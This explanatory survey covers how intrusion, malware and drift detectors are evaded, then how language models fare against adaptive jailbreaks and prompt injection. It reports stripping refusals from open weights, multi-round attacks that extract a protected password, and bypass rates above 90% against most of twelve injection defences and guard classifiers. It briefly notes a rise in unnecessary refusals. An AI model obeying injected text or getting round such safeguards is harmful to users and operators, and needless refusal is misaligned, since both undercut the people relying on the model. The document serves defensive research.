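An intrusion detector looks for signs that someone has broken into a computer or network. Spam filters and malware detectors classify one message or file at a time, but an intrusion detector classifies a continuous record of activity, nearly all of it from ordinary users and programs. An intruder who controls one program can add harmless-looking activity to that record.

### What the detectors read

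A host detector monitors a single computer. The oldest designs read system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. Many newer ones turn such records into a provenance graph. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and each edge records an event, such as a program writing to a file. Because the graph links each event to earlier ones, a detector can detect when a web browser has saved a file, run it and then contacted an unfamiliar server. Depending on the design, the detector raises an alarm about a whole graph, a period of time or a single node.

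A network detector analyzes the traffic between computers. Some detectors examine the contents of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Others examine flows, which summarize connections with details such as duration and the number of packets and bytes. Graph-based detectors treat computers as nodes and connections as edges, and score each edge.

Host and network detectors can learn from labelled attacks, as malware detectors do. They can also use anomaly detection, learning what normal activity looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. This needs no examples of attacks and can in principle catch new ones. Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), consider training on known attacks unsound for intrusion detection because it relies on assumptions about how attackers will behave. But unusual activity is often harmless, such as when an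 employee installs new software. An anomaly detector gives as narrow a verdict as a spam filter, but it has to learn the whole range of what people normally do on a machine. An attacker has to resemble that normal activity to evade the detector.

### Mimicry of system calls

In a mimicry attack, an intruder makes malicious activity look normal without losing its harmful effect. Wagner and Soto developed the idea in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) and tested it on a detector named pH. The detector records every run of six consecutive system calls that a program makes in normal use, then counts later runs that are not in its record.

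A simplified detector that checks pairs of consecutive calls shows the weakness. If a program normally makes calls A, B and C in that order, the detector records the pairs AB and BC. An attack that uses only A and C produces the unfamiliar pair AC and raises an alarm. But if B doesn't affect the attack, the attacker can insert it between A and C and do the same harm using only familiar pairs.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server, then chose an existing attack on that server more or less at random, which pH detected. An automated search found no way to hide the attack completely by adding harmless calls, because it could not reach three of the attack's calls through the server's normal sequences. After the researchers rewrote the attack to do similar damage without those three calls, the search found a version with no unfamiliar runs, so no alarm threshold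 would have caught it. They checked this version against the detector's record but never ran it as a working attack. They tested only one attack, one server program and one detector, which they considered enough to show that the risk existed but not how large it was.

By 2006, mimicry also worked against network detectors. One of them, PAYL, learned how often each byte value appeared in normal web traffic. It could catch every attack disguised with the best publicly available tool, but it missed attacks whose byte frequencies closely matched those of normal packets. A version that counted pairs of bytes did only slightly better, because the operator had to set a much higher alarm threshold to avoid false alarms.

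### Mimicry in provenance graphs

A provenance graph holds far more context than a short run of system calls. But it can have millions of edges, so a detector has to compress it into a short summary before comparing it with normal activity. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an intruder could exploit the information this summary leaves out. They added normal-looking activity around an otherwise unchanged attack and tried it on five graph-based host detectors, three of which they had to rebuild themselves. Every altered attack evaded the detector it targeted.

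The 100% success rate covers more than 100 recordings but few distinct attacks. One dataset contains 100 recordings of a single browser attack. The researchers also tested three of the detectors on one intrusion from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two of them missed that intrusion once it included 80,000 extra events, less than 2% of the recorded activity. ProvDetector missed it after only 10,000. It judges a graph by its 20 most unusual paths, which limits how much activity an attacker has to add.

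The attacks worked even when the attacker did not know every setting. When Goyal and colleagues changed an important setting in each of three detectors without adjusting the attacks, the evasion rate stayed at 100% in all but one case, where it was 86%. In a live test on virtual machines, an intruder who could not read the victim's logs set off no alarm in any of the three detectors. But some of the intruder's harmless activity ranked among ProvDetector's 20 most unusual paths, so an analyst who looked there might have noticed something.

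A general-purpose attack program did much worse. After seven days of training, it had never evaded StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors. A test that used only this program would have made StreamSpot look secure.

### Newer host detectors

Developers often test later detectors against mimicry attacks, but usually with one that someone else designed for older systems. *ProvAgent* (2026) checks whether a program's behaviour fits its identity. Its developers applied Goyal and colleagues' published attack code to a DARPA recording and report stable detection. They did not adapt the attack to ProvAgent's identity checks, so this was a static test.

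*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that adding 1,000 to 5,000 edges modestly lowered its detector's accuracy score but did not hide the malicious activity. Goyal and colleagues had needed about 9,000 edges to hide every browser attack from ProvDetector and at least 40,000 to hide them from two other detectors. The graphs differ, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the 2026 test may have added too few edges to test the detector well. In *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), some attacks with added normal-looking activity evaded a newer graph detector, and the additions made the core of the attack harder to locate.

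A separate 2026 review of host-based detection, also titled *SoK*, points to other defences. KnowHow withstood several mimicry attacks, according to its developers. R-CAID ties its representation of activity to root causes.

Such defences are useful only if the detector also finds undisguised attacks. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) compared several detectors in a shared software framework. R-CAID's average scores on three DARPA recordings were 0.10, 0.00 and 0.00, where 1 is best. The original R-CAID program might do better than the framework's version, but an attacker would have little need for mimicry against a detector with scores this low.

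Published accuracy figures can hide such problems. ThreaTrace, another graph-based host detector, reports a precision of 0.938, which would normally mean that about 94% of its alarms were correct. Moon and colleagues found that only seven of its 994 alarms, or 0.7%, flagged items on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious items. The published calculation also gave credit for neighbouring items up to two links away. Of the nine published programs that Moon and colleagues inspected, four used the test labels to choose a model or threshold. Removing this use of the labels from two designs lowered their average scores by 0.16 to 0.33.

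### Changes that no real traffic could contain

Many attacks on network detectors change the numbers in a flow record without changing any traffic, but those numbers depend on one another. If a connection carried ten packets and 5,000 bytes, its average packet size must be 500 bytes. An attack program that changes only the average, to 100, creates a record of an impossible connection. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that values such as port numbers also have meanings in network protocols, so an attacker can't change them freely. Attacks on malware detectors have the same problem, because the altered features may not correspond to a working file.

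*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that many altered records contained impossible values or broke the relationships between values. When the researchers allowed only valid records, the severity of most attacks fell by 52% to 99.8%, although some attacks remained fairly effective. A test that allows invalid records could therefore exaggerate an attack's effect by a factor of two to several hundred.

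Studies can also inflate evasion rates by giving the attacker unrealistic access. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises studies that let an attacker see the full training data or query the detector without limit. On a real network, repeated probing might itself raise an alarm.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) altered flow features without requiring the results to obey network protocols. They make clear that they treat successful evasion as a weakness of the model and do not claim that every altered record could come from real traffic.

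Researchers who alter packets avoid many impossible combinations, but they still need to check that the attack works. *PLAA* (2026) tested altered packets from five simulated attacks against six network detectors. It compared the length, timing and rate of the traffic that evaded detection with those of the original malicious traffic. Rate matters because an attack that floods a server fails if the traffic becomes too slow. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes two other methods that stay within the limits of real traffic and never query the target. Both need training data that resembles the victim's network, which an outsider may not have.

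### Adding connections to a network graph

An intruder may be able to evade detection by adding harmless connections around the malicious traffic, without changing that traffic. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) tested this attack against three detectors on four datasets. In four of the 12 combinations, the detector had flagged no malicious connections before the attack, so there was nothing to evade. The table shows the other eight, and its evasion rates cover only malicious connections that the detector had flagged before the attack.

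| Detector | Dataset | Connections added per target | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | LANL | 2 | 100% |
| VGRNN | LANL | 2 | 100% |
| VGRNN | CI-2017 | 2 | 100% |
| Euler | LANL | 5 | 100% |
| Euler | OpTC | 10 | 100% |
| Argus | OpTC | 20 | 100% |
| VGRNN | OpTC | 50 | 93.8% |
| Argus | CI-2017 | 50 | 0% |

Most of these rates are based on hundreds of flagged connections, but VGRNN had flagged only three of 119 on CI-2017. Argus failed completely on two datasets and resisted completely on another, so its design alone does not explain its robustness.

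An intruder could realistically make the added connections from a computer they already control. They are less likely to have the white-box access that the attack used to calculate which connections to add, and without it they would probably need more connections.

Zhao and Hassan also built a much simpler detector that scores each connection without a graph model. It ranked first on two of the four datasets and ran up to 575 times faster than the slowest system. The simpler detector has no graph calculation for this attack to exploit, though other attacks might work.

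Flawed datasets add to the uncertainty. CI-2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a laboratory dataset with scripted attacks. The original release had labelling and construction problems. Another of the four datasets consists of recordings from a large organisation's network, into which researchers inserted scripted attacks. Real intruders may behave quite differently from either set of scripts.

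The method for choosing a threshold can also determine whether a detector catches any attacks, and so whether an attacker needs to evade it. Pikachu, another detector in the study, used the labelled test data to set its threshold. When Zhao and Hassan set it on earlier data instead, the share of attack campaigns it detected on LANL fell from 59.6% to zero. Euler set its threshold from a random sample, and on one dataset its detection rate varied by 70 percentage points between runs.

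### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if malicious events are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million events are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 900 correct alarms, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless events, which adds 9,990 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

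If half of the million events were malicious, as in some malware test sets, about 99% of the alarms would be real at the same error rates.

When attacks are this rare, tightening the threshold to flag more events soon produces more alarms than a defender can check. The next table uses hypothetical detection rates for the same million events.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
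|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Strict | 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

The strict threshold catches 50 more malicious events than the original one but adds 9,990 false alarms, or about 200 for each extra detection. If analysts can check only 2,000 alarms, the operator must use the lenient threshold, which misses 300 malicious events even when no one is trying to evade it.

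Successful evasion might also be hard to notice. If an adaptive attack got half of the 900 detected events past the original threshold, the number of alarms would fall by only 4%, from 10,890 to 10,440.

This calculation treats each event separately, but an intrusion usually produces many events, and one correct alarm may be enough to expose it if an analyst sees that alarm. Moon and colleagues simulated a system that limits how many alarms it passes on. In one recording, with a limit of ten, the system discarded both correct alarms about an attack because earlier alarms had filled the queue. In another, it kept alarms about both attacks with a limit of ten but lost them with a limit of five.

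Operators may not even know what false positive rate they have chosen. Some host detectors set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of normal activity. If later activity resembles the sample and no scores are tied, the chance that a harmless item exceeds the highest of *N* scores is

1 / (*N* + 1)

This gives about 100 false alarms per million harmless items with a sample of 9,999 items, and about 1,000 with a sample of 999. The false positive rate therefore depends on how much data the operator collected. When Moon and colleagues reduced the sample for one detector, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

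### Why learned detectors are seldom used alone

In *Outside the Closed World*, the 2010 paper that the Stanford slides cite, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations rarely used machine learning to detect network anomalies despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding attacks unlike them. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong product, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

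An anomaly alarm may also give the analyst little to work with, since it shows that activity is unusual but not whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson added that normal network traffic varies greatly and that researchers lack good public data for testing. Because of these difficulties, they advised limiting a detector's task.

Many of these problems remain. *ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that industry is still reluctant to adopt provenance-based detectors, even though researchers have reported near-perfect accuracy. In replay tests of 18 combinations of network detector and dataset, Zhao and Hassan found none that could raise alarms as events arrived.

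Hand-written rules can also be evaded. The 2026 *SoK* review cites an analysis of Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, which found that small changes to commands or program details could evade many of them. Using several detectors together does not guarantee protection either, since Goyal and colleagues hid the DARPA intrusion from three learned detectors at once by combining two kinds of mimicry.

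## Retraining, ageing models and attackers who respond

Most robustness tests leave the detector unchanged while an attacker tries to evade it. In practice, its owner can retrain it, the attacker can look for a new way to evade it, and the cycle repeats. A detector that is easy to bypass but is repaired within hours may protect people better than one that resists attack for a month and then stays broken for another month.

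### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter both gain and lose points. In two of their three scenarios, the spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one for each word added or replaced, so changing more than 20 words was never worthwhile. In the third, the penalty depended on the number of characters added. The filter gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for each spam message it missed, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked.

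The spammer first made the changes that took the least effort to get each message past a naive Bayes filter. The researchers then built a new filter designed to account for this strategy. For each incoming message, it estimated the probability that a spammer had produced it by altering another message. The table covers 481 spam messages, with a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail.

| Spammer's changes | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the new filter |
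|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter also blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages when spammers added words, while naive Bayes blocked two. Spammers in this game rarely send unaltered spam, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate.

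These results favour the defender because the filter adapted last. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other, they fell into a repeating cycle. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter learned to associate those words with spam. The spammers then dropped them, so the words became signs of legitimate mail again. The filter's score alternated between two values, but it always beat plain naive Bayes.

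The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows everything about the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unlikely to hold in practice, but expected that each side could make a rough guess.

### Repeated retraining against one attacker

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* applies a similar game to Windows malware. The researchers trained an attack program to evade a detector, added the files that evaded it to the detector's training data, and started the attack again on the retrained detector. They repeated this for three to five rounds, with a separate detector for each of three malware families.

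| Malware family | Evasion rate without retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining barely helped against DCRat. The attacker produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before it ran out of successful changes. Retraining would have looked ineffective in a test that stopped after the first round, and might have looked perfect in one that tried only the original evasive files.

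The final rates are based on very little data. Each detector had 500 files for training, tuning and testing combined, half of them malicious. The percentages imply about 50 malicious test files per family, so the 1.89% for Strab probably reflects a single file. A detector with a true evasion rate of 5% would have about an 8% chance of stopping all 50. The attacker also used the same program throughout. McFadden and colleagues' hardened Android detectors also did well against familiar changes, but failed when attackers could make new ones.

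### How long a system stays exposed

Suppose attackers need an average of *a* days to find a bypass and defenders then need *b* days to repair it, after which the search starts again. The system is exposed for this share of the time:

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

Repair speed can matter as much as resistance to attack. If *a* is 30 and *b* is 3, the share is 3/33, or 9%. If the values are swapped, it is 30/33, or 91%. A detector that attackers bypass every three days would still have a 9% share if its owner repaired it in about seven hours.

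The formula does not account for the possibility that several groups search at once and keep searching during a repair, in which case the next bypass may be ready before defenders close the last one. The repair time has to include the days before anyone notices the problem, and the owner may never learn how many there were. The formula also treats every exposed day as equally harmful, although an intruder may need only an hour to steal a database. And it assumes that neither side changes its effort in response to the other.

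Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, include that response. Their defender first invests in finding weaknesses and repairing them, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If the attacker finds weaknesses at rate *s* and the defender finds them at rate *m*, the attacker gets there first with probability

*s* / (*s* + *m*)

Suppose an attacker working alone would need 30 days on average to find a weakness, and a defender 60. The attacker then finds it first two times out of three. Cutting the repair time from 30 days to three reduces the average exposure per weakness from 20 days to two, but the chance of a break-in is still two in three.

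Faster repair can lower that chance by making attacks less profitable. In the model, the attacker gives up once

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr* / *c*

Here *μ* is the repair rate, *v* is what the attacker gains per day of access, *r* is how quickly the attacker finds weaknesses per unit of effort, and *c* is the cost of that effort. If the left side is only a quarter of the right, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the repair rate lowers the attacker's success rate to about 29%. But a defender may sensibly stop short of full deterrence if it would cost more than the losses it prevents. These results are theoretical, and Majumdar and Chavan illustrate them with calculations instead of real attacks.

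Repeated testing and repair would eventually remove every weakness if each round had a real chance of finding each remaining attack, the repairs worked, and later updates did not undo them. With *N* possible attacks and at least a probability *ε* of finding each one per round, the chance that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance per round, it takes 225 rounds to bring that bound below 1%.

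Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair also stops related attacks. If each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random and a repair stops only that attack, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, finding every family takes about 520 rounds.

The guarantee is weaker when new kinds of input keep appearing, for example because a developer lets a chatbot hold longer conversations or use more tools. Defenders may eventually stop any given attack, but there may always be another that works. This favours detectors with a fixed, restricted input format, though even a malware detector with a fixed list of features accepts far too many combinations of them to test individually.

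### Concept drift

Detectors can also get worse without any attack because of concept drift, a change over time in the items they check or in how those items' features relate to the correct verdict. For example, new apps may use features that were rare in the training data, or a permission that once suggested malware may become common in legitimate apps.

For a fair test, researchers therefore have to train the detector and set its threshold on earlier files, then test it on later ones. If they mix several years of files and split them at random, they can end up training the detector on files from 2020 and testing it on files from 2018. The training data then includes later versions of the same malware, which the detector's owner could not have had in 2018.

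Retraining on recent data helps with ordinary drift, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that it does not by itself deal with adversaries. Attackers change their behaviour in response to the detector, whereas ordinary drift would happen regardless of the detector.

### Ageing Android detectors under attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines both problems together, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven types of detector in two main ways. In fixed training, they trained a detector on one year's apps and tested it on apps from later years without updating it. In updated training, they trained it on all apps up to a given year before testing it on later ones. Some detectors used static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others used counts of the system calls an app made while running.

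The researchers prepared their main attack on a simple stand-in model, then tried the altered features on the real detectors. In the table, attack success is the share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed. Each cell gives two averages, first for fixed training and then for updated training.

| Features and where the apps ran | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
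|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7% → 82.7% | 49.8% → 56.3% | 22.2% → 25.6% |
| Static, real phone | 86.1% → 87.4% | 59.6% → 61.5% | 18.2% → 23.6% |
| System calls, emulator | 74.3% → 60.5% | 72.8% → 57.2% | 0.3% → 3.1% |
| System calls, real phone | 78.2% → 69.3% | 77.3% → 66.6% | 0.2% → 2.6% |

Detectors that were not retrained lost more accuracy under attack as the gap between their training and test years grew, with a correlation between 0.56 and 0.76 (1 would be perfect). Ordinary ageing caused part of that loss, but in several cases accuracy fell faster under attack than on unaltered apps.

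The study concludes that updated training reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. The averages support this conclusion only for static features, and even there the attack success rate rose. With system calls, updated training did worse on every measure. The researchers suggest that including old apps can make a detector's learning more stable but also weaken what it learns from recent ones.

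Small differences in these averages deserve little weight, because the figures are hard to reconcile. If a detector classifies 86.1% of unaltered apps correctly and an attack overturns 18.2% of those correct verdicts, its accuracy under attack should be about 70%, but the reported figure is 59.6%. The low success rates for system calls may also reflect tight limits on the attack, which could change each count by at most one. A second attack never succeeded, largely because rounding its changes to valid values removed most of them. The researchers altered only features and built no working apps, so the results don't show how often real malware would evade detection.

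### Hardening a detector that adapts to drift

Some detectors are designed to keep up with drift. The image-based detector that Li, Akil and Bertino attacked retrains each month on a fixed collection of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. During training, a second model learns to distinguish old files from new ones using the detector's internal representations, while the detector learns to make the two hard to distinguish, so that it will rely on signs of malware that hold in both periods. This matters because 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared the month before.

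The researchers trained the detector on one month's files and tested it on the next, for five successive months. The table gives averages for the undefended detector and three hardened versions. The white-box figures are for the larger of the two limits on changes.

| Version | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success | Unaltered malware caught | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
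| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Hardened against the white-box attack | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Hardened against the black-box attack, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Hardened against the black-box attack, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Hardening worked only against the kind of attack used in training. Both versions hardened against the black-box attack still failed completely against the white-box one. Hardening against the white-box attack also gave negligible protection against the black-box one, since the difference between 12.9% and 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months.

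Adding attacked copies of older malware to the training data did more harm than good against the black-box attack, but it cut the success rate of the weaker white-box attack from 28.6% to 3.2%. The researchers think this is because the black-box changes are specific to each program, so what the classifier learns from old files doesn't apply to new ones.

The harmless files had no dates, so the researchers assumed that harmless software did not change over the period. The test therefore measures drift in malware only, and false alarms could be more common on newer legitimate software than they were in the test.

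### Attacking the drift detector

A separate model can look for drift by flagging files unlike the training data. Analysts then inspect these files and add them to the next training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked such drift detectors together with the malware classifiers they support in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most tests, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files in a month, about 8% of the Windows files. To succeed, malware had to look benign to the classifier and stay out of those 500.

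The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and practised on stand-in models. Against the Windows classifier alone, larger changes to the features raised the success rate from about 78% to between 96% and 100%. But when a drift detector called CADE was also in use, making already large changes even larger could lower the overall success rate. CADE measures how far a file is from typical examples, and large changes made the malware look unlike anything in the training data.

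Another drift detector, Transcendent, did not have the same advantage because it measures how far a file is from the boundary between malicious and benign. A heavily altered file deep on the benign side can therefore look normal to it. Whether a second model helps depends on what it measures.

Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning with correctly labelled files. The attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless files, hoping the retrained classifier would treat it as a sign of safety, and then added the same pattern to malware. With 4,000 poisoned Android apps in the training data, small changes got about 87% of malware past the classifier, compared with about 72% without poisoning. On Windows, poisoning added little because the largest changes already worked almost every time.

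Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE has to keep enough detail about each file to reconstruct it, and it has limited room near its typical harmless examples. As poisoned files crowded that area, training moved files with the hidden pattern further away, where they looked unusual.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but the tests were limited. The attacker prepared each change against one stand-in model at a time instead of the whole system. PAD-SMA's second model stopped attackers who ignored it but failed against those who adapted to it. The poisoning tests favoured the attacker, though, because every file added during retraining was poisoned.

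### What retraining can undo

Owners of narrow classifiers can retrain them quickly, then rerun them on every stored malicious file and compare the verdicts automatically. A chatbot's answers are harder to check this way.

But retraining also lets attackers influence a classifier through its training data. The Android poisoning result shows that correct labels do not fully prevent this. Wrong labels can do far more damage, as Košťál and Jureček found when mislabelled files made up only 0.5% of the training data.

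An update can also make a detector miss malware that it used to catch. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues call this security regression in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025). Suppose an old detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files. After an update, it catches 60 of the files it used to miss but misses 40 that it used to catch. Average performance shows only the net gain of 20 files, so the update looks like an improvement even though 40 known threats can now get through.

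In their tests, updated classifiers missed as much as 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously detected. Retraining on all the old and new files would reduce the risk of forgetting, but it soon becomes impractical. Ghiani and colleagues cite about 450,000 new malware samples a day, and antivirus companies' collections can grow to billions of files. Many update methods therefore use only new files, or new files and a small sample of old ones.

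*MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers could bring back old malware, or slightly modified versions of it, after a detector has forgotten it. Signatures can still catch exact copies, but small modifications can defeat them. Ghiani and colleagues propose penalising an updated model during training when its output moves away from the old model's, especially on files the old model got right. This roughly halved the regression and kept detection competitive in most cases.

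General models can also lose old protections. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training weakened a language model's safeguards. They also warn that keeping an old attack in a test set doesn't help if nobody fixes the updated system when it fails the test.

### Whether narrow classifiers get faster repairs

The published evidence does not show that narrow classifiers can be repaired faster than general models. A fair comparison would time each repair from the first successful bypass until users had a working fix, then check that the fix stopped related attacks and kept old protections. None of these studies does that for a narrow classifier, let alone for a general model as well.

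They mostly report computing time instead. Li, Akil and Bertino's most practical hardened detector took about 46 minutes a month to produce, including the attacks used for training. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem, label 500 files, test for false alarms and deliver the update. Yang and colleagues assumed a month for retraining rather than measuring it. Labelling can also be slow. Joyce and colleagues waited 30 days to get reliable labels, which would be a long time to leave a bypass open. A company could issue a signature in the meantime, but that would fix the product without making the classifier more robust.

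Developers can also repair a product built on a general model without retraining the model. They can restrict its tools, rewrite its instructions or update a guard classifier around it, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. In that last case, the general model's defence depends partly on how quickly developers can update a narrow classifier, so timing repairs to whole products would not show which kind of model is easier to repair.

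## General models under adaptive attack

A general model's first defence is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for wording that doesn't trigger a refusal. The model usually has no alarm threshold like a malware detector's.

### How a model learns to refuse

A general model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, some of which gives it harmful knowledge. Its developer then trains it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grading process scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns to reason before it answers and to follow OpenAI's safety policies as it reasons. For biology, the training examples include real conversations, invented ones and mixtures of the two.

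OpenAI also uses adversarial training, in which attacking models search for prompts the main model handles badly. The possible phrasings of a request are too many to list, unlike the code fragments available to the attacker in McFadden and colleagues' study.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, which implies about twice as many unnecessary refusals. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter policy for users it considers high-risk, much as an operator might lower a detector's threshold.

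Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The jailbreaks AISI found produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

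### What an attacker learns from a reply

An attacker can word a jailbreak in almost any way, spread it over many messages and use the model's replies to improve each new attempt. A chatbot may explain what it objected to, suggest a safer version of the request or answer part of it. These replies give an attacker far more information than a malware detector's score does.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much it helps an attacker to see the defender's replies. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one scenario the model has to protect a password, and in another it has to assess a research paper without accepting forged review scores. Three models each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15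 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender began each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These are revised figures; the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. Attack success was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

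Extra tries alone would raise the success rate somewhat, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios. An attacker with 15 tries that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one with 15 tries but no history succeeded in none. Some of that difference may come from the second attacker unknowingly repeating itself.

Letting the defender remember earlier rounds also reduced the attack success rate, from 57.4% to 31.5%. The rate fell further, to 14.8%, when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. The main test used a defender without memory because a real attacker can often get around the defender's memory by opening a new conversation.

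The averages hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the password from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests, from GPT-5.4 in six and from Gemini in three. With the forged review scores, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A general model's average therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers included, whereas a malware detector's evasion rate describes a single task.

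Jain and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph to the defender's instructions that told it to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successful attacks with forged review scores fell from 13 of 45 to none, but those in the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45. Rewriting the instructions is quick, as F5 argues, but here it fixed only some of the weaknesses.

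Successful attacks were often specific to their target. When replayed, they worked again on the original model 67.2% of the time but on a different model only 11.8% of the time. Testing a new model only with attacks that worked on other models can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

The benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks, and people can use strategies that such models won't. The defenders also had no real tools, so the results measure what a model wrote rather than damage it caused.

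### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Developers have proposed many additions to ordinary refusal training. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security conference, tested twelve of them. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations adapted four methods of attack to these defences: calculations using the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search that kept rewriting its best attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

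The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use the prompt to emphasise the user's real task, had rates as low as 1% when *The Attacker Moves Second* tested them on the same benchmark's fixed attacks. The next table shows how all twelve defences did against adaptive attacks.

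| Kind of defence | Name | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI's detector | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
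| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test for tampering | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The four filters are guard classifiers. Three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The automated attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score, as in many black-box tests of malware detectors. To succeed, the attacker had to get past the filter and also redirect the model behind it, so its success rates reflect failures by both.

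PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the twelve defences. This is weak evidence that filters are more robust, because the tests differed and the filters raised more false alarms than the other defences. Many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked many legitimate messages. People in the competition produced 123 successful attacks even under the strictest filter setting. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

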